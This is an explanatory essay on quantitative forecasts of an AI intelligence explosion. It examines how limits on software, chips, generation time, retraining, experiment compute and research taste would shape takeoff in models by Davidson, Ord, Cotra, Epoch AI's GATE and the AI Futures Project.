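| Chip technology | 6 | 18 | about a year to replace the existing stock of chips |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 23 | years to build a chip factory |
| Chip production with all solar energy | 9 | 32 | no estimate |

The delay for chip technology is inferred from sales. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but Nvidia's AI chip revenue has recently doubled about every 12 months, which suggests that it takes about a year to produce as many chips as already exist.

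In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced about one improvement the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, Davidson and colleagues expect room for about four such improvements from software, two from chip technology, and two to five from chip production, depending on whether industry expands into space.

Simple addition may understate the total, because the limits affect one another. More and better chips create room for software designed to use them, so software that had reached its ceiling on one generation of hardware could start improving again on the next.

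Most of the extra room would take a long time to use. If chip production doubled once a year, using the factor of 300,000 available on Earth would take 18 years, and the further billionfold increase in space would take another 30. AI and robots might build factories much faster than people do, but yearly doublings would add only 0.6 OOMs of production in the first two years after full automation. For a forecast of those two years, the software ceiling matters far more than the amount of sunlight.

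Over a longer period, the height of the software ceiling affects whether progress pauses. In a scenario Davidson and colleagues call rapid, software improves by at least 6 orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in designing and building chips, and growth from hardware takes over before anyone notices software slowing down. If software has less room to improve, progress may flatten early and pick up again as industry expands, with AI far beyond human ability arriving only after a long delay. A model that includes only software would show this early flattening as the end of the takeoff.

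## Limits on the speed of progress rather than on its final level

A takeoff can stop accelerating long before it nears a ceiling. If rounds of improvement cannot get any shorter, capability may keep rising at a high but steady speed. If research runs short of something that AI labour cannot replace, such as computing power for experiments, progress can slow even though software still has plenty of room to improve.

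### Generation time

The equation dS/dt = kS^m treats the feedback loop as instantaneous, so an improvement speeds up research the moment someone finds it. In practice, AI researchers have to find the improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it can help with the next one. In Forethought's paper on the dynamics of explosions, Toby Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He compares the loop to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap.

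Ord proves that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if all the generations together take a finite amount of time and their gains add up without bound.

Suppose four successive generations of AI take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months to develop, so the fourth is finished at month 22.5. If the development time keeps halving, infinitely many more generations are finished before month 24. If no generation can take less than a month, only one more is finished by then, at month 23.5.

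Even if each generation is shorter than the last, infinitely many may not fit into a finite time. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second 12/2, the third 12/3 and so on, the hundredth ends after about five years and the thousandth after about seven and a half. The total time grows slowly but has no upper bound. The condition on gains rules out a different case, in which progress has a ceiling even after infinitely many generations. If the first generation adds one OOM, the next half an OOM, the next a quarter and so on, the gains add up to only 2 OOMs.

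Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. To see how a minimum generation time affects a forecast, suppose each generation in the example multiplies effective compute by ten.

| | No floor | One-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| Gain reaches 3 OOMs | month 21 | month 21 |
| Gain reaches 11 OOMs | month 24 | month 29.5 |
| Gain reaches 16 OOMs | month 24 | month 34.5 |
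| Shortest generation on the way to 11 OOMs | 9 hours | 1 month |
| Shortest generation on the way to 16 OOMs | 16 minutes | 1 month |

The floor greatly lowers the peak pace of progress without changing the early milestone or the eventual size of the jump. With the floor, progress never exceeds 12 times its starting pace, whereas without it the last generation before an 11-OOM ceiling runs about 1,000 times as fast as the first. The floor also changes the effect of a higher ceiling, which makes the fast period last longer instead of mostly making the finish faster.

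### A floor does not always end acceleration

A minimum generation time keeps capability finite at every date, but growth can still accelerate if each generation improves capability by a larger factor than the last. If monthly generations multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, the average time per doubling falls from a month to half a month, a quarter and an eighth, and approaches zero as the pattern continues. Ord therefore warns against judging whether a singularity is possible from doubling times, which depend on both the length of a generation and the size of its gain.

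Progress becomes a steady exponential only if each generation improves on the last by a fixed proportion. If each generation adds a fixed amount instead, progress becomes linear. Ord finds a fixed proportion quite plausible, but he doesn't derive it from anything about AI research.

The height of the floor is also uncertain, because the loops in AI research vary widely in length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and rewriting the scaffolding around a model can take seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An AI agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding might gain something at first, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model never changes. If so, a long takeoff would depend on slower loops.

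A company or government could also impose a floor on generation time. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes enforced pauses at certain capability levels and limits on how much capability may increase in a month. If every new system had to spend a month in safety tests before it could work on its successor, the one-month floor in the example above would hold even if training took a day. He also suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

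### The four phases

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a maximum capability to get a takeoff with four phases. At first, human researchers set the pace and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, research approaches machine speed, generation times fall, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, fully automated research makes capability grow exponentially again, but at a much faster rate than at first. Finally, growth levels off as capability nears its maximum.

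In this account, the acceleration comes from the change from human speed to machine speed, so it ends when that change is complete. Ord's last two phases together form a logistic curve, so the warning of the levelling comes late, and at machine speed it would also be short.

Davidson and Houlden simulate only the period after full automation, and their starting speed-up already includes most of the move to machine speed. If generation times reached their floor at that point and each generation brought the same proportional gain, software would keep growing at its initial rate. With their ranges for the initial speed-up and the ceiling, and a hard stop at the ceiling, the chance of three years of AI progress in one year would still be about 60%. The chance of ten years of progress in one year would be about 10%, compared with 18% in their model, and ten years of progress in four months would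 be impossible.

### Training each new system from scratch

Training is the most obvious source of a long generation time, because a new frontier model takes about three months to train. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it, because better training methods also allow shorter training runs. A method that needs half the computation can produce a more capable system in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time.

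One rough estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To keep up with the faster pace, training must then take half as long, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. Each doubling of the pace therefore requires six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining has a much larger effect if the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, because it raises the number required from one to two.

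The calculation assumes that a company can shorten training by splitting it across enough chips. It also assumes that research and training happen one after the other. In practice, researchers can keep improving the software while a model trains, which would reduce the delay.

A simple simulation in the same note gives much longer delays. It begins with research suddenly running about ten times faster than today, while the latest training run took 100 days. The company then spends half its chips on research and half on continued training. The new training has to add a lot before it outweighs the original 100 days, and after 60 days it has raised total effective training by only 60%. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinite in the simulation.

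| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 30 days | Retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The two methods disagree mainly because they assume different starting points. The 20% figure applies if companies have been shortening their training runs as research sped up, whereas the simulation applies if full automation arrives suddenly, when training runs are still long. Neither method includes improvements to prompting, tool use or running costs, which can take effect without a new training run.

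Davidson and Houlden later added retraining to their main model, and it hardly changed the results.

| Amount of AI progress | Period | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 3 years' worth | 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 4 months | 12% | 14% |

Surprisingly, an extra obstacle slightly raises the chance of ten years of progress, probably because Davidson and Houlden apply the correction in both directions. When progress speeds up, some of the gain goes into shorter training runs, and when it slows down, the company has time for longer training runs, which partly make up for the slowdown.

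The second effect is much stronger in their equation. In the main model, the exponent e = p(1/r − 1) sets each doubling time. The retraining version replaces e with e/(1 + |e|). With p = 0.3 and r = 2.4, each doubling in the retraining version takes 10% less time than the last, compared with 11% less in the main model. But when r has fallen to 0.1, each doubling takes 1.7 times as long as the last, compared with 6.5 times in the main model. No doubling in the retraining version can take more than twice as long as the one before, so this version mostly removes the stall near the ceiling.

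The variant lets training time keep falling without limit, but Ord expects it to reach a minimum that further improvements cannot lower. In an extreme run, with r starting at 3.6, p at 0.3 and room for 80 doublings, the pace rises about 180-fold with retraining, compared with 444-fold without it. If training took three months at the start of that run, it would take half a day at the peak.

### More researchers on the same chips

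Computing power for experiments could end the acceleration even if generation times kept falling. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that more labour can always make up for a fixed number of chips. Economists use a more general formula that lets the modeller choose how well one input replaces the other:

R = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As before, R is research input, L is labour, C is experiment compute and α is the weight on labour. The new exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes L^α C^(1−α), the version that Davidson and Houlden use. If ρ is below 0, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so R can never exceed (1 − α)^(1/ρ) C.

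The next table uses α = 0.5 and starts with L = C = 1. The second row multiplies labour by 900, which is what Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation implies (30 copies of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast). The third row multiplies labour by a further million.

| Labour | Research input, ρ = 0 | Research input, ρ = −0.2 | Research input, ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
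| 900 | 30 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 900 million | 30,000 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 32 | 4 |

The effect on the pace of progress is smaller still, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.6 in the law of motion, a 32-fold increase in research input makes software progress 8 times faster, and a fourfold increase makes it 2.3 times faster. Eightfold is Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up on the first day of full automation. At ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could not speed up progress more than eightfold.

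Acceleration ends when the returns r fall to 1, well before research input reaches its maximum. At ρ = 0, 1% more labour always gives 0.5% more research input. At lower values of ρ, the gain starts at 0.5% but shrinks as labour grows, which lowers r even though the model sets no ceiling on software. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 once labour has grown 5.4-fold at ρ = −0.2, or twofold at ρ = −0.5. If r starts at 2.4, labour must grow about 790-fold at ρ = −0.2, or 14-fold at ρ = −0.5, before r reaches 1.

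All four of these increases are smaller than 900-fold. So if α = 0.5 describes the balance between labour and compute at an AI company today, and chips stay fixed, r would already be below 1 on the first day of full automation. If α = 0.5 instead describes the balance after full automation, the acceleration would still happen but be short. This question does not arise in models with ρ = 0, because the benefit of extra labour is the same at every balance.

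Once research input has stopped growing, the law of motion becomes dS/dt = kS^(1−β). With β = 0.25 and S starting at 1, the solution is

S = (1 + kt/4)^4

Software then grows only as the fourth power of time, so it never stops improving, but its growth rate keeps falling. Suppose the limit on research input leaves software progress eight times as fast as before, with software initially doubling about every 11 days. Software doubles about 11 times in the first year, but 24 doublings, which equal three years of recent AI progress, take more than 11 years. Over that span, progress is slower than it has been recently, because until now companies have kept adding staff and chips. With the same limit but Chan and colleagues' β of about 1, software would grow by roughly the same amount each year. Without the limit on research input, and with no ceiling, software would become infinite in about 11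 months under Davidson and Houlden's medians.

### How well labour replaces compute

Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from how AI companies respond to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to salaries and its share of company budgets stays the same, ρ is 0. If its share falls, labour and compute are poorer substitutes and ρ is below 0. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the formula to data from four AI companies. Labour and compute looked like good substitutes in one version, but poor ones in the version that allowed for the growing size of frontier models.

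Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls these findings inconclusive. The data are limited because outsiders can estimate how many people an AI company employs but not how many of them do research, and they have no figures for how much computing power companies use to run AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. That shows how much companies use experiments today, but not how well they could manage with fewer.

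Interviewing researchers doesn't settle the value of ρ either. Davidson and Houlden report that the AI 2027 team interviewed AI researchers, who thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In the formula above, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the same cut slows progress by 50% at ρ = 0, by 54% at ρ = −0.2 and by 58% at ρ = −0.5. The researchers' guess suggests that compute matters somewhat less than α = 0.5 implies. But no interview could distinguish a 50% slowdown from a 58% one, even though ρ = 0 allows unlimited speed and ρ = −0.5 allows progress to become only 2.3 times faster.

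Davidson replied to the compute objection in April 2025. He found it implausible that unlimited numbers of highly capable AI researchers could make progress only a few times faster, as estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy would imply. He also expected such researchers to find approaches that need fewer experiments. This is a good argument against a fourfold limit on speed but a weaker one against a 32-fold limit, and the acceleration can end without the fourfold limit.

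Eth and Davidson instead reply that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for experiments as well as for AI labour. If each doubling of software halves the computation an experiment needs, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments. Labour and the number of experiments then both double with software, and so does research input, whatever the value of ρ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, r would be 2.4, and the compute bottleneck would disappear from the model.

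Better software can relieve a shortage of experiments only if the experiments can be made smaller. A test of how a method behaves at the scale of the largest training run has to use about as much computation as that run, however good the software is. Davidson and Houlden reduce r only modestly for fixed chips because they think the most useful experiments are about that large, but the same view makes it harder to argue that better software would relieve the shortage. Their modest reduction also relies on a recent record in which labour grew much less than it would under full automation. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues show staff at leading AI companies growing two- to threefold a year, or perhaps 10- or 20-fold over three years, compared with 900-fold at full automation.

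### Erdil and Barnett's one order of magnitude

Erdil and Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last for more than one OOM, and a modest shortage of experiments would be enough to stop the acceleration by then. In the formula, if r starts at 1.2 with labour and compute in balance, acceleration ends after one OOM when ρ is about −0.15. That is closer than either value in the table to 0, which Davidson and Houlden assume. Software would keep improving beyond one OOM, but ever more slowly. If r started at 2.4, the same ρ would let acceleration continue for almost 4 OOMs, so Erdil and Barnett's disagreement with Davidson and Houlden, who expect several OOMs, is as much about r as about compute.

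Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or almost three orders of magnitude. That makes it hard to argue that good ideas run out after one order of magnitude. But companies were adding staff and chips throughout those years, so the result doesn't show how much progress they could have made with a fixed amount of both.

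A 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham's team also cites, gives the sceptics more support. They found that algorithmic progress in pretraining multiplied efficiency by 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only by 1.5 at small scale, which is less than half as fast in logarithmic terms. If many improvements help only on larger computers, a company that cannot increase the size of its training runs would make slower algorithmic progress than in the past. Davidson and Houlden already multiply r by 9/16 for this reason, a similar cut, so the finding supports their adjustment more than it adds a new objection.

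### Whether the loops sustain themselves

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration without more staff or chips. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort (λ/β in the law of motion). The second is how much more effective research becomes as AI systems become more capable, and the third is how much more capable the systems become as algorithms improve. Under full automation in Davidson and Houlden's model, the last two multiply to α, and the condition reduces to r > 1. The three-quantity condition also applies while humans still do part of the research.

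One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. It calculates that acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point rise makes AI research and development at least 15% more productive. Based on what AI companies' engineers report about their own work, it estimates that the actual effect has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. If so, the effect is about 60% as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

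Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. Estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency at the frontier range from 2.5-fold to tenfold, which alone makes the return on research uncertain by a factor of about 2.5. Engineers' reports are also weak evidence of how much research as a whole has sped up. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing recently, so their result doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

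The models also allow a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then fades. Suppose an AI company splits its computation equally between two processes, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times more efficient cuts the total computation needed by 45%, and making it a hundred times more efficient cuts it by 49.5%. Overall efficiency can at most double unless the first process improves too. AI may well help unevenly in this way, because it is easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a new model design is better.

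Rapid progress can also be limited to one kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI systems that become very good at improving algorithms, and perhaps at coding and mathematics, where checking an answer is easy. Other abilities might not accelerate at all if they depend on data the systems lack. A forecaster tracking algorithmic efficiency would then see a takeoff, while one tracking the economic value of AI might see steady progress.

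According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If research steps must be done in sequence, and a tenth of the time goes to steps that AI cannot speed up, research can become at most ten times faster, however capable AI becomes at the rest.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham write that an acceleration might stop early for lack of data, training compute, computing power to run AI researchers, or experiments. It might also stop early because AI improves only certain algorithms, or only skills useful for research. They don't consider the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and they cannot rule out an acceleration that is both rapid and long.

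Some of the bottlenecks would also ease if AI raised economic output or a company's revenue, because the money could buy more chips and data. To account for this, Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of these economic loops to that of the software loop and check whether the total exceeds 1. If the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, the economic loops would have to add more than about 0.4. They would act more slowly than the software loop, because spending has to turn into working computers before it affects research.

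In a 2026 paper on feedback loops in innovation, Davidson and colleagues get a more explosive result when they combine loops. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't reverse this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. In an earlier, non-mathematical piece, Forethought estimated that the chance of each loop sustaining acceleration by itself was about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

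These results are compatible with the finding that today's loop is too weak, because they apply to a world where AI has already taken over software research and other inputs keep growing. The six-year singularity also depends on loops that can become arbitrarily fast. By Ord's theorem, any minimum time for training a model or building a chip factory would rule out the infinite value, though growth could still become very fast before that limit mattered.

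## How models that include chips, spending and automation end

In Forethought's software-only model, a single ceiling ends progress by reducing the returns to research. A broader model also needs separate limits on company spending, on the quality and number of chips, and on the gains from further automation, which run out when AI has no human work left to take over. The curve can therefore bend several times, and some of the bends come before full automation and delay it.

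### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. As *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains, Cotra compared the computation needed to train such a system using 2020 methods with the computation a developer could obtain. She estimated the computation needed from the human brain and other biological comparisons. The computation a developer could obtain depends on hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency.

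Cotra let hardware, spending and algorithms grow exponentially at first and then saturate along logistic curves. Tom Davidson gives the growth rates in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run grows quickly until it reaches about $200 billion, roughly 1% of US output at the time. After that it grows by only 3% a year, about as fast as the economy.

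The spending limit alone greatly slows growth in this forecast. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Once spending grows by only 3%, the three trends together give 1.8-fold a year, and each order of magnitude takes more than twice as long. The essay puts the total growth needed at about 12 orders of magnitude, which would have taken until about 2042 at the early pace. Cotra's median date was 2050, and slower growth after the spending limit is enough to explain the difference.

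AI never helps with research in this model, so there is no intelligence explosion that a ceiling could stop. The forecast ends with the date when a developer can afford the training run, and it doesn't include a peak pace of progress or a jump in capability. The model's limits can only delay that date, or prevent it from ever arriving if the curves flatten below the training requirement.

### The Full Takeoff Model

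Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added the feedback loop, in which AI gradually takes over research on software and chips, along with work in the rest of the economy, and so speeds up further progress. He measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them. His later work with Houlden covers a later period, and Forethought presents it as the more careful treatment of software after full automation.

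Davidson's best guess is that full automation requires 10^36 FLOP of training with 2020 algorithms, while 20% automation requires 10^32. AI then has 4 OOMs of effective compute to cover, though he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. His report for Open Philanthropy limits several inputs along the way:

- Spending on the largest training run stops at about 1% of world GDP, or roughly $1 trillion.
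- Spending on hardware research also stops at 1% of world GDP.
- AI systems working on software research can use at most about 20% of the world's computing power.
- The share of the world's chips in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a maximum. A few years after investors recognise AI's potential, it stands at about 10%.

These are assumptions about what companies and governments would choose to do, not about what is physically possible. Davidson drew the growth rates from precedents such as semiconductor sales and wartime munitions production, and he calls his treatment of investment "hacky".

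The limit on the share of chips clearly lengthens takeoff. In a simplified calculation without AI automation, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising and by 0.4 OOMs a year afterwards. Growing by 4 OOMs takes about 8 years, but growing by 2 OOMs takes only 2 to 3 years because the rising share provides about half of the increase. The limit on training budgets matters much less, since AI typically reaches full automation before a training run costs 1% of world GDP. The limit on hardware research spending is also far off. Annual spending was below $100 billion when Davidson wrote, and at his assumed growth of 17% a year it would take more than 13 years to increase tenfold.

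The model also assumes that machines and equipment perform a fixed share of tasks, which neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would raise GDP only about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. Computing power for experiments limits software research in the same way. These bottlenecks limit the pace but not the final level, because the economy can build more equipment and chips.

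| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Simplified, no AI automation | 8 |
| Full model, no AI automation | 12 |
| Full model, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 random runs | 3 |

A tenth of the random runs take less than 0.8 years and another tenth take more than 12.5. Davidson varied each input separately to see which most affected the length of takeoff. The computation needed for full automation mattered most, followed by the size of the gap between 20% and 100% automation, the penalty for adding researchers in parallel, and the returns to software research. The other three inputs on his list are how easily AI can automate research, how much the tasks left to people slow research down, and how far longer thinking can replace training. None of the seven is a ceiling on hardware or software, which makes sense because the measure stops at full automation.

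Davidson estimates what follows full automation but doesn't forecast it in detail. He expects AI to go from matching professionals to greatly surpassing them in less than a year. Software was doubling about once a year through human effort alone, and he expects the first doubling after full automation to take a month or less. He also thinks progress would more likely than not keep accelerating after that until AI's total output had risen by several orders of magnitude.

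### How the first two forecasts have aged

Davidson's model, given a wide range of training requirements, put the median date for full automation at 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's method did. Both dates now look late because algorithms have improved faster than expected, not because of the ceilings. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the models' inputs with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the measured rate was 200%.

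Cotra relied mainly on the 16-month doubling time from OpenAI's study of image recognition, but assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching an old image-recognition system had become an easy task.

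At 10.7-fold growth a year, 12 OOMs take less than 12 years instead of almost 22. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and Crox's rerun of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers gives 2030. The AI Futures Project reports that other reruns give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. These newer dates still rely on the old guesses about how much computation full automation takes, and no measurement has yet confirmed those guesses.

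The error also shows that a sensitivity analysis reveals little when its ranges are too narrow. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised her for treating algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices as fixed numbers rather than uncertain ones. Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, thought the forecast depended almost entirely on hardware continuing to improve, and mentioned algorithmic progress only in passing.

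### The ceilings in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* model has the most explicit ceilings. It simulates a planner who divides economic output among consumption, chips, research and other investment. As AI takes over more work, output rises and the planner has more to invest. GATE's default ceilings are as follows.

| Quantity | Level in 2025 | Ceiling | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, in FLOP per year per dollar | 10^18 | 10^23 | 10^21 to 10^25 |
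| Software efficiency | 1 | 10^4 | 50 to 10^8 |
| Computing power, in FLOP per year | about 10^28 | 2 × 10^38 | 9 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^41 |

The hardware ceiling follows a method from Davidson. It multiplies the most computation conventional chips could do per joule by the number of joules a dollar might buy if electricity became ten times cheaper, and spreads the cost over ten years. But the energy figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, while the starting level uses the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. By the paper's conversion, 16-bit arithmetic takes 16 times as much energy. Using 16-bit arithmetic for both would lower the ceiling to about 10^22 and leave room for 4 orders of magnitude of improvement instead of 5.

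The software ceiling is, in Epoch AI's words, "highly speculative". The parameter table has 10^4 and the accompanying explanation has 10^5. Epoch AI considers three arguments, which give very different answers:

- A theoretical minimum for training an image-recognition system suggests about 10 OOMs of room.
- A comparison between human learning and Davidson's 10^36 FLOP suggests about 12.
- Software has improved by about 4 OOMs since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks another 4 more likely than not.

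The default is close to the lowest of these figures. The image-recognition argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that one picture per category is enough. It uses a theorem about how many parameters a network needs to fit a given number of data points, and sets that number to 1,000, the number of picture categories. With all 1.3 million training pictures in the standard dataset, the same calculation leaves about 4.4 OOMs.

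The limit on computing power comes from heat. Epoch AI assumes that computers can release at most 1% as much heat as the Earth gives off, and multiplies that by the best efficiency of conventional chips. Only part of the installed computing power remains usable as the total approaches this limit:

usable computing power = Q / (1 + Q/C)

Q is the installed computing power and C is the limit. When Q is a tenth of C, 91% of Q is usable. If Q grows exponentially, the usable amount follows a logistic curve exactly.

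Hardware and software efficiency follow Gompertz curves instead, and the slowdown starts in 2025, well before full automation. In *GATE*, software efficiency initially doubles about once a year. If research spending kept the underlying rate constant, software would gain 2.7 OOMs in nine years without a ceiling, 2.3 with a ceiling at 8 OOMs, and 2.0 with a ceiling at 4 OOMs. The hardware ceiling would reduce growth by another 0.1 OOMs over the same period.

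According to the AI Futures Project, the model's median inputs put full automation in 2034, so the relevant period is nine years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) lost to the default software ceiling equal eight or nine months of growth. The ceiling also means that software can improve by only about 2 OOMs after full automation, whereas Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate is 6. The model's default settings therefore allow hardly any software explosion, and most later growth has to come from chips.

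### More workers but not better ones

Davidson's model and GATE are also both limited by how they measure automation. In *GATE*, AI automates no additional tasks until training reaches a lower threshold of effective compute. The automated share then rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100% at an upper threshold, after which more training has no effect on it.

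The economy can keep growing, because more computing power runs more AI "digital workers". But each one counts only as a substitute for people. The work done on a task depends on the number of humans plus the number of digital workers, which is the computing power assigned to the task divided by the amount one worker needs. Above the upper threshold, a larger training run doesn't automate another task or reduce the computing power each worker needs, which is already at its minimum. The planner would never again have a reason to train a more capable system. Better software would still help, but only by letting the same chips run more workers.

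With the model's default values, the computing power available in 2025 could supply about 200,000 digital workers spread evenly over all tasks. If software and computing power both reached their ceilings, they could supply about 4 × 10^19, or five billion for every person alive. The model cannot represent any worker having an idea that no human would have had.

This understates late progress if the systems' ability matters more than their number, as it often does in research. Counting a smarter system as several ordinary ones, as Davidson and Houlden do, could fix this. The AI Futures Project points out that Davidson's and Epoch AI's models both continue past full automation, but that neither group claims to model that period well.

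Assuming that automation reaches 100% can also make late progress look too fast, because it removes a limit on output. In a simplified version of Davidson's model without equipment, when AI automates a fraction f of tasks, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f)^3, however many AI systems there are. The limit is 8-fold at 50% automation, 64-fold at 75% and 1,000-fold at 90%, and it disappears at 100%. If people had to keep doing even a tenth of the work, for legal or practical reasons, growth would eventually stall, which cannot happen for this reason in a model that assumes full automation.

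### Three stages in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, distinguishes better research from more research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, divides its forecast into three stages.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", which could replace a company's entire coding staff. To estimate when it will arrive, the group extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, and adjusts the trend for changes in computing power, staff and help from AI. The second stage ends at full automation, with a "superhuman AI researcher" that matches the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. The third stage ends with superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median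 professional.

Research effort in the model is research taste multiplied by the number of useful experiments a company can run. Extra coders allow more experiments, but a fixed supply of chips limits how many. The group's 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2-fold to about 200-fold. Chips don't limit the gains from better taste in the same way, because better judgement makes every experiment more valuable.

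The share of coding that AI can automate stops at 100%, as in the earlier models, but taste keeps improving past the human level. Taste also has a limit, which it approaches gradually, growing a little more slowly than an exponential. The AI Futures Project describes the last stage as ending when AI approaches the limits of intelligence. It says these limits slow progress somewhat but usually don't have much effect on how long it takes to reach superintelligence. That is plausible, because a milestone only two such gaps above the best humans could be far below the limit.

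The upper limit on taste is harder to establish. In the model, a researcher at the threshold of the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and every further three standard deviations multiply taste by about the same factor. One reader who had discussed the model with its developers wondered whether a system nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good. The developers' survey of 12 people supports a constant factor within the human range, but it cannot show whether the factor stays constant above that range.

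### When the explosion fizzles

Full automation does not guarantee an explosion in this model. To isolate the effect of taste, the AI Futures Project asks whether each doubling in the speed of AI research would take less time than the last if only taste improved. With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to returns r of about 0.8. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the earlier *AI 2027* model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

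Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into three and a half months, so the limit on taste would have to end the acceleration. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take a little over two years and twenty take more than fifteen, so progress slows greatly while still far below any limit of intelligence.

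More chips can speed up a takeoff that has slowed. They allow more experiments and larger training runs, and larger runs produce AI with better research taste. A company in this position would still reach superintelligence, but its pace would depend on how quickly it could add computing power. The *AI 2027* model held computing power fixed, so it gave higher probabilities to both very fast and very slow takeoffs than a model that lets computing power grow.

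### Slower growth in chips and staff

The AI Futures Project also assumes that computing power and staff will grow more slowly as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. This slowdown is separate from the limit on taste. It starts before full automation and affects every stage, even if intelligence has no limit. Lower projections for chips and staff pushed the forecast for a superhuman coder back by about a year compared with the *AI 2027* model.

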